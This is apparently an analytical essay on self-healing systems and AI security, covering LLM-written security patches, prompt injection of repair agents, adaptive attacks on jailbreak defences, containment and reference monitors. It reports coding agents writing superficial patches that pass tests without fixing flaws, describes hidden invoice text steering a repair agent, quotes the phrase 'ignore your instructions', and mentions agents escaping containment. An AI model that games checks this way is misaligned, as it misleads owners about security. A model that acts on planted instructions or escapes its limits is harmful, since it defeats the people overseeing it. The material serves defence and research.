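A patch can stop the known attack without removing the flaw. Suppose a program crashes on an invoice with 1,000 lines because it reserved too little memory. A patch that rejects invoices with exactly 1,000 lines would pass a test that uses the original invoice, but an invoice with 1,001 lines would still crash the program. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch that hides the flaw and breaks part of a feature is worse than no patch, because the owner believes the problem is solved. Developers also train models on patches that passed such tests, which can teach the models to write superficial patches.

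Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving two simpler coding agents the crashing inputs from the competition. One, Claude Code, wrote patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 planted flaws. Two people reviewed the patches by hand and found no correct patch for 20 of those 53 flaws (38%). For the other agent, the figure was 26 of 57 (46%).

Some of these patches treated only the symptom, for example by putting a fixed limit on an endless loop instead of correcting the condition that should have ended it. Others changed what the program did. One stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours along the edges of pictures, an error the library's tests did not cover.

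Both agents used a model from February 2025, but the problem persisted with newer ones. In 2026, 1Password's research lab had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 patches for six recently disclosed flaws. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the results:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw completely | 26% |
| Left at least one way to exploit it | 49.3% |
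| Fixed it but changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Introduced a new security problem | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw and added another way to exploit it | 2.2% |

The percentages are based on only six flaws and could be quite different for another selection. The effect of guidance is more informative. Good advice about the fix raised the models' success rate to 65%, while wrong advice lowered it to 15.2%. Successful patching therefore seems to depend largely on an accurate diagnosis.

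The developers of LiteLLM, a program companies use to connect their systems to AI models, used AI to write a patch for a flaw that researchers at TrendAI had reported. The researchers got around the patch in less than a second, according to etn.se's *AI:s säkerhetspatch knäcktes på en sekund*. Attackers were already trying to use the flaw to steal cloud credentials.

Flaws in AI applications themselves may be especially hard to patch. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested how well coding agents repair flaws that attackers exploit through a language model's output, for example by getting the model to write a harmful database command. Of the failed repairs, 27% to 44% kept the application working but didn't stop the attack, and another 11% to 25% stopped the attack but broke a legitimate function. The agents often blocked particular words in the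 model's output instead of limiting what the output could do. For the invoice agent, this would be like blocking the phrase "new bank account" when the attacker could write "updated payment details" instead.

People also get fixes wrong. ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed* reports that about a quarter of 805,663 attempts by developers on a training platform failed. The exercises differed from 1Password's, so the figures don't show how much better people are.

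Teams can catch more bad patches by testing patches more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues discuss accuracy for five competition systems, whose share of correct patches ranged from 23% to 100%. The two lowest scores came mostly from bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Shellphish's system, which scored 100%, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, although it may also have faced easier flaws. BetaNews' *Google builds new AI agent to improve code security* (2025) reports that Google's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, and that researchers checked every fix before submitting it.

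### Replacing the compromised part

A drone can't wait in mid-air for 45 minutes while a system writes and tests a patch. If its software shuts down because of an attack, the drone may crash. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) proposes replacing the part under attack with a substitute prepared in advance.

Chameleon divides a vehicle's autopilot software into 12 to 26 *compartments*, each a group of functions that performs one task, such as updating the altitude. It records each compartment's inputs and outputs over about 100 missions, then trains a small neural network for each compartment to predict the outputs from the recent inputs. During a mission, a monitor checks that the program jumps and writes to memory only where it should. If a compartment breaks these rules, Chameleon disconnects it and uses the network's predictions instead.

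The substitute works differently from the compartment, so unlike a second copy, it probably doesn't have the same flaw. A buffer overflow usually depends on the attacker sending more data than the program expects, but the network always receives a fixed number of values and does the same arithmetic with them.

Salehi and Pattabiraman tested Chameleon on five simulated missions in which an attacker exploited a buffer overflow to feed the vehicle false data. They counted a mission as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination, a limit based on the accuracy of ordinary GPS. They compared Chameleon with Gecko, an earlier system that replaces a compromised compartment with fixed default values.

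| Response to the attack | Mean distance from destination | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 7.8 m | 5 of 5 |
| Gecko, with default values | 48.2 m | 0 of 5 |
| None | 271 m | 0 of 5 |

Gecko can also use substitutes that developers write by hand, but the comparison left these out. Chameleon's worst result was 9.6 metres, so a slightly stricter limit would have produced some failures. On three real vehicles, it increased processor use by 8.5%.

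False alarms do little harm in this design. Salehi and Pattabiraman replaced compartments when no attack was under way, and all ten simulated missions still finished within 8.9 metres of their destinations. An owner can therefore let the detector trigger the replacement automatically.

Chameleon does nothing if the monitor misses the attack, and its threat model excludes attacks that change data without breaking the monitor's rules. An attacker can also keep sending false inputs to the substitute. This shouldn't give the attacker control of the program, but it may worsen the predictions. The original flaw remains until somebody patches it.

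The method suits compartments whose behaviour follows regular physical patterns. A network trained on an invoice agent's past decisions would be a poor replacement for the agent, since it might learn to accept the same fraudulent invoices.

### Checking a recovery plan before it runs

Repairing a cloud service often takes several actions in the right order, such as isolating a faulty server, starting replacements and redirecting traffic to them. A language model can write such a plan, but a bad plan may cause more damage than the original problem. *Safe and Adaptive Cloud Healing* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PASE that tests each plan on a model of the cloud service before carrying it out.

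A language model first summarises the service's logs, measurements and alarms. It then writes a plan using only actions from a fixed library, such as restarting a service or adding capacity. A second model, trained on records of past repairs, predicts how each action would change the service. PASE uses these predictions to score the plan, Π:

F(Π) = −E[λ₁ × Risk + λ₂ × Severity]

Risk is the predicted danger of overloading the service's resources, and Severity is how much of the fault would remain after the plan. E is the average over the simulated outcomes, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight each part. PASE carries out the plan only if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it can prompt the language model for another plan or record the case for later analysis.

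Tan and colleagues evaluated PASE on faults injected into OpenStack, a widely used cloud platform. Its average safety score was 0.89, compared with 0.58 when it carried out plans without checking them. The check didn't slow recovery, which took 72 seconds with it and 77 without it. An earlier system took 85 seconds, so PASE was about 15% faster. They claim an improvement of over 40% in the abstract, but PASE was only 37% faster than the slowest system with a reported time, which took 115 seconds.

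All these tests involved faults, not attacks, and the scoring formula measures only the health of the service. Restarting a server that still has the attacker's program on it could score well, because the service would work again. To handle attacks, the check would need more conditions, such as the server passing attestation before it receives new keys.

PASE also does worse at first with unfamiliar problems. When Tan and colleagues introduced a new kind of fault, PASE's success rate started at 40% and passed 80% after about 15 attempts. An owner recovering from an attack may not get 15 attempts, particularly if some actions are irreversible.

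### When the repairing agent is the next victim

Ciocarlie and colleagues argue that AI agents could make self-repair practical where earlier methods failed. Agents can read both program code and written instructions, and can examine large amounts of material at once with equal care and without tiring. They combine knowledge from fields that human experts usually specialise in, and an owner can run copies of one agent on many systems. Ciocarlie and colleagues therefore expect agents to write a suitable repair during an attack.

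The same paper points out that AI is well suited to writing exploits because checking whether one works is usually easy and takes few resources, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. Patches are harder to check, because a test can show that one attack now fails but not that every variation of it will.

A more serious objection is that an attacker could take over the repairing agent. Ciocarlie and colleagues warn that agents have the weaknesses of the models they run on, and that autonomy and privileged access make the consequences worse. To find out what happened, the agent, like Hugging Face's log-reading agents, has to read logs, error messages, emails and files that the attacker may have written. This exposes it to prompt injection, which *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) attributes to "instruction boundary collapse".

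Suppose the wholesale company has a second agent that repairs the invoice agent. The repair agent reads the malicious invoice as evidence, including hidden text that identifies the day 8 backup as the last clean one, although that backup contains the false bank details. If the repair agent can also issue keys and change the payment rules, the attacker may gain more from the repair than from the original attack.

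The attacker doesn't have to control the agent. In 1Password's test, wrong advice was enough to make most patches fail, so a misleading log entry that points to the wrong cause might have a similar effect. Perkins and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in the earlier ClearView system, where a compromised computer could report false observations and cause ClearView to write a harmful patch for all the others. They suggested reproducing the error and testing the patch on trusted computers first, but the 2008 exercise excluded such attacks.

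The owner can reduce the danger from instructions hidden in the evidence by giving the agent that reads it no keys and no way to change anything. The agent fills in a form with a few fixed choices, such as which backup to restore and which keys to replace. A conventional program, which never reads the attacker's text, carries out the request. Hidden instructions might still take over the agent, but they could then influence only what it enters in the form.

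Those choices can still do harm, since the form lets the agent pick the backup from day 8. The conventional program has to check the plan against information the attacker couldn't change. For example, it could compare the bank details in the chosen backup with the signed contract, and reject the backup if they differ. It could also restore a copy first and test the original attack on it. PASE has a fixed library of actions and checks its plans, but its predictions come from the service's own logs and measurements, which an intruder might have altered.

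The company can require an employee's approval for steps that nobody can undo. The repair system could suspend payments and quarantine suspicious notes within seconds, since both are reversible, but it would have to wait for approval before deleting the notes or sending a replacement payment. The employee should see the original evidence as well as the agent's summary, since an attacker who had misled the agent would have influenced the summary too.

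The value of a person's approval depends on how well they understand the repair. Emilio Pinna of SecureFlag, which makes the training platform, told ITPro that developers who can't fix a flaw themselves can't reliably tell whether an AI has fixed it. An accountant at the wholesale company can confirm a supplier's bank details by phone, but would need a security specialist to judge a change to the agent's code.

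## What can be guaranteed against attackers who adapt

Researchers tested many of the defences and repairs described so far against attacks chosen in advance. A real attacker can find out how a defence works and design the next attack to get past it. Such an *adaptive attacker* needs only one method that works, so the owner has to stop all of them.

Suppose the wholesale company buys a filter that blocks 1,000 out of 1,000 known malicious invoices. The filter may have learned to recognise them by phrases like "ignore your instructions". If so, an attacker who announces the new bank account in a supplier's ordinary language will get through, and one who can try ten wordings needs only one to work. The perfect score measures only how well the filter recognises those 1,000 invoices, which the attacker has no reason to send.

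### The record of re-evaluations

Researchers first learned from image classifiers that a defence can stop standard attacks but fail against attackers who adapt to it. An *adversarial example* is an image with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier name the wrong object. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on hiding the information that standard attacks use to adjust an image step by step, but the classifier remained easy to fool by other means. The team got around six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

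By 2020, nearly all designers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but this didn't help much. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around all 13 defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences.

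Defences for language models have also failed against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. Most of the defences had originally let through almost no attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, stopped about 99% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but fewer than 5% of the adaptive ones. Another relied on keeping a prompt secret from the attacker. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about its design and 95% of the time when the attacker knew it.

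Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human testers. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the testers together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the testers, because a case counted as broken if any one of them broke it, but a company with a public mailbox also faces many attackers at once.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't.

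At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 138 independent attempts. In practice, attempts aren't independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth, so some tasks must be much harder to attack than others.

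*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. When groups of AI agents looked for new attacks, the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 150 tries in 87% of the test scenarios and up to 320 tries in 66%. Against weaker attacking models, it withstood 150 tries in more than 96% of scenarios. The tests used mostly harmless actions as the attacker's goal, and Google had switched off the protections outside the model, so the results don't measure the risk to users of the finished product.

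### Turning repair against its owner

These evaluations tested whether an attack gets in. An attacker who knows a system repairs itself can also exploit the repair, as Wu and colleagues did when they used restored checkpoints to get malware released.

An attacker's simplest method is to set off false alarms. Suppose the invoice agent resets whenever a detector finds suspicious text, and each reset takes 10 minutes. 144 emails would then keep it out of service all day. The company could limit the agent to three automatic resets a day, but the attacker could use those up with decoys and then send the real attack. So after the third alarm, the system has to suspend payments and call an employee. The company has to pay someone to be on call, and the attacker can still interrupt the service, but can no longer take control of the agent by using up its resets.

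A milder response is to quarantine the suspicious email and leave the agent running. This also gives the attacker less information, since a visible reset reveals that the system detected the last wording. But if the agent had already acted on the email, the damage would remain until someone checked.

A patient attacker can plant a change and wait until every backup contains it, which takes about three months if the company's oldest backup is 89 days old. Keeping a few backups for years makes waiting less useful, but at 20 notes a day, going back 90 days would erase 1,800 legitimate notes. A log of every change and its source, stored where the agent can't alter it, would let the company remove only what came from the attacker. The log takes up little space, but it may preserve personal data that the company is obliged to delete, and tracing everything derived from a false note is error-prone.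 The company can also look for false notes before the last clean backup is deleted. If it compares all bank details with the signed contracts every week, a false account number can survive for only a week. Someone has to do this comparison, and it works only for facts that have an independent record.

The third method is to cause such obvious damage that the owner goes back to an older version with a known weakness. With AI models, this can undo a lot of progress in resisting attacks. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash withstood 150 tries in 31% of scenarios, while Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in only 3%.

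A version counter like the ones that protect firmware can block old software. When restoring the agent, the company should take only the notes from the backup and combine them with the current model, rules and list of revoked keys. The company then has to keep old notes compatible with new software, and it has nothing to fall back on if the current version is faulty. A second approved version with the same security fixes would provide a fallback, but the company would have to maintain and test both.

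### Why no detector is perfect

All of this would be easier with a detector that never made a mistake. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, showed that defending against viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs, is infeasible in large classes of systems. Part of the reason is that no program can identify every virus without error. His proof, which also appears in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, works by contradiction:

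1. Suppose there is a detector, D, that can examine any program and always determines correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program, CV, that runs D on CV itself and then does the opposite of what D concludes.
3. If D concludes that CV is a virus, CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D concludes that CV is harmless, CV infects other programs, and D was wrong again.

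No such D can exist. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends this limit to any question about a program's behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program. An owner can still use one that errs in a single direction, such as one that rejects every program it can't prove harmless. That detector would block CV, along with many legitimate programs. The owner can also still check a file's hash, which depends on the file's content and not on what it would do when run. Resetting a machine from a clean image removes a virus without anyone having to recognise it, which is a major reason for scheduled resets.

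Another option is to restrict the system. Cohen (1984) concluded that only three kinds of system could be protected: those that limit sharing, share nothing, or can't treat information as general instructions. He thought only the first was practical. An agent that reads email is very far from the third kind, since any text it receives may act as an instruction. A repair agent that can only fill in a form with fixed choices is closer to the third kind, at least for that step.

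Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice, even if none can work in theory. Cohen's proof doesn't apply directly to a single model's weights, because an owner could in principle try every possible input up to a certain length, though there are far too many to try in practice. The undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed likewise depend on the search requiring too much computation, not on a logical contradiction.

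### Scores, proofs and cost bounds

Claims about security take several forms, which can fail in different ways. One is an *empirical score*, which reports how a defence performed against particular attackers with a particular budget. It can reveal a weakness, but Nasr and colleagues point out that even the best evaluation can't prove a defence secure. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way of training models to resist prompt injection, is unusually careful about this. An automated attacker made no progress in most of the paper's tests, but the paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness because the attacker's search received no signal to learn from.

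A proof covers every attacker who fits its assumptions, including those using methods nobody has thought of yet. In secret sharing, for example, an attacker with too few shares learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. The guarantee can fail if an assumption is false. CIDER's recovery within a fixed time depended on a working network connection, which a hostile router could block.

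A *cost bound* is a claim that an attack requires at least a certain amount of time, money or computation. Cryptography offers very strong cost bounds, though they rest on mathematical problems that researchers believe, but haven't proved, to be hard. Nasr and colleagues contrast these with a defence that a group of GPUs can overcome in 24 hours. Most figures for AI systems are weaker still, because they record the resources researchers used in a successful attack, and the next attacker may find a way to use fewer. GPUThor made Rowhammer attacks far faster, and the number of fine-tuning steps that trained safeguards were claimed to withstand also fell. An owner who bases a reset schedule on such a figure will probably have to shorten it.

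### Making "the system heals itself" testable

Suppose a vendor tells the wholesale company that its product "heals itself". Nothing that happened could prove this wrong, since the vendor hasn't said what will heal, how quickly or after what kind of attack. For the invoice agent, a testable promise might read:

> The attacker can send the agent any email or document, knows how the recovery system works, and may take full control of the agent and its operating system. The attacker cannot alter the boot code, the key-issuing system or the backup server, and cannot block the network for more than an hour. Within 24 hours of a compromise, whether or not anyone notices it, the machine will restart with approved software and new keys. Within two hours after an employee identifies a false note, the agent's memory will no longer contain that note or anything derived from it, but will still contain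 at least 95% of the legitimate notes. This guarantee does not cover payments already sent or data already copied.

The part of the guarantee that covers software and keys could be proved, given hardware like CIDER's. It limits how long a single intrusion lasts, but the attacker can break in again after the restart if nobody has fixed the flaw.

The part about memory needs a score, because repairs of an agent's memory often miss something malicious or delete something legitimate. The company could give outside testers the full design and a copy of the system, and let them choose what to plant and how long to wait. If attacks like theirs succeeded 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts would all fail with a probability of only

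0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 300 failed attacks of one kind, the company could be fairly confident that such attacks succeed less than 1% of the time, but a tester with a new idea could still succeed on the first attempt.

### Securing the system or the model

Researchers disagree about where to put most of the effort. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper from May 2026, later revised, argues that owners should treat the model as an untrusted component, the way an operating system treats an ordinary program. A separate program, the *reference monitor*, would check every action against a written policy before it happens. For the invoice agent, the policy could forbid payments to any account that doesn't match the signed contract. That rule would hold even if an email had completely fooled the model.

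The paper lists three advantages of explicit policies. People can see which rule blocked an action. They can check the policy and the monitor against a specification, instead of only trying known attacks. And if they tighten the policy, everything it used to forbid remains forbidden, which retraining a model does not guarantee.

One argument for improving the model itself is that training has already achieved a lot. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an AI attacker at OpenAI and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Fewer than 4% of the attacker's attempts succeeded against the finished model in scenarios not used in training. GPT-5.6 also withstood all the human attacks in a 2025 dataset. It resisted between just over half and 89% of the hardest attacks kept out of training, and the researchers describe robustness as "far from solved". A robust model helps in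 every application without anyone having to write a policy for each one. It can also prevent harm that no rule about actions would catch, such as a misleading summary of a dispute with a supplier.

Adaptive tests favour rules over filters so far. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against an attacker who could see only whether each attempt had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter named PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the adaptive ones succeeded. CaMeL and ROPE, which track where each piece of information came from, held up much better, since rewording a false account number doesn't change its origin. (Some of the same researchers developed ROPE.)

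The defences made the agents less useful. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also prevented the most legitimate work. PIGuard and another filter cut the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half. Vague requests were the most dangerous. Against PIGuard, 54% of attacks succeeded when the user let a document determine the action, compared with 17% when the request specified everything. A request like "Pay this invoice" falls between these two cases, because the user chooses the action but the invoice supplies the amount and the account.

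Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested rule-based defences mainly on fixed attacks, as they did with filters that later failed. In their own test, the rule-based system Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they used only one small model and one handwritten attack.

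Another limit is that nobody can write all the rules beforehand, because people give agents loosely worded tasks that change as the work goes on. If a language model writes the rules instead, the guarantee again depends on a model. The monitor must also distinguish trusted from untrusted information, but when a user pastes an attacker's text into a request, that text looks like the user's own.

Some critics doubt that any system can contain a sufficiently capable model, and the escape of OpenAI's agents through a shared package server in July 2026 seems to support them. The revised version of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the containment was incomplete, because the server could make connections for the agents that they were not allowed to make themselves. That explains this escape, but it doesn't give an owner a way to check in advance that no such route remains.

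The two positions overlap. The position paper argues that system-level rules should complement robust models, and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely on training alone. For repair, the system-level argument is stronger. Recovery begins after the model has been fooled, so the backups, keys and reset mechanism must be out of reach of a model that does whatever the attacker wants. A more robust model makes recovery necessary less often. If an attacker needs 300 emails instead of 3, the company is more likely to notice them and can reset the agent less frequently.
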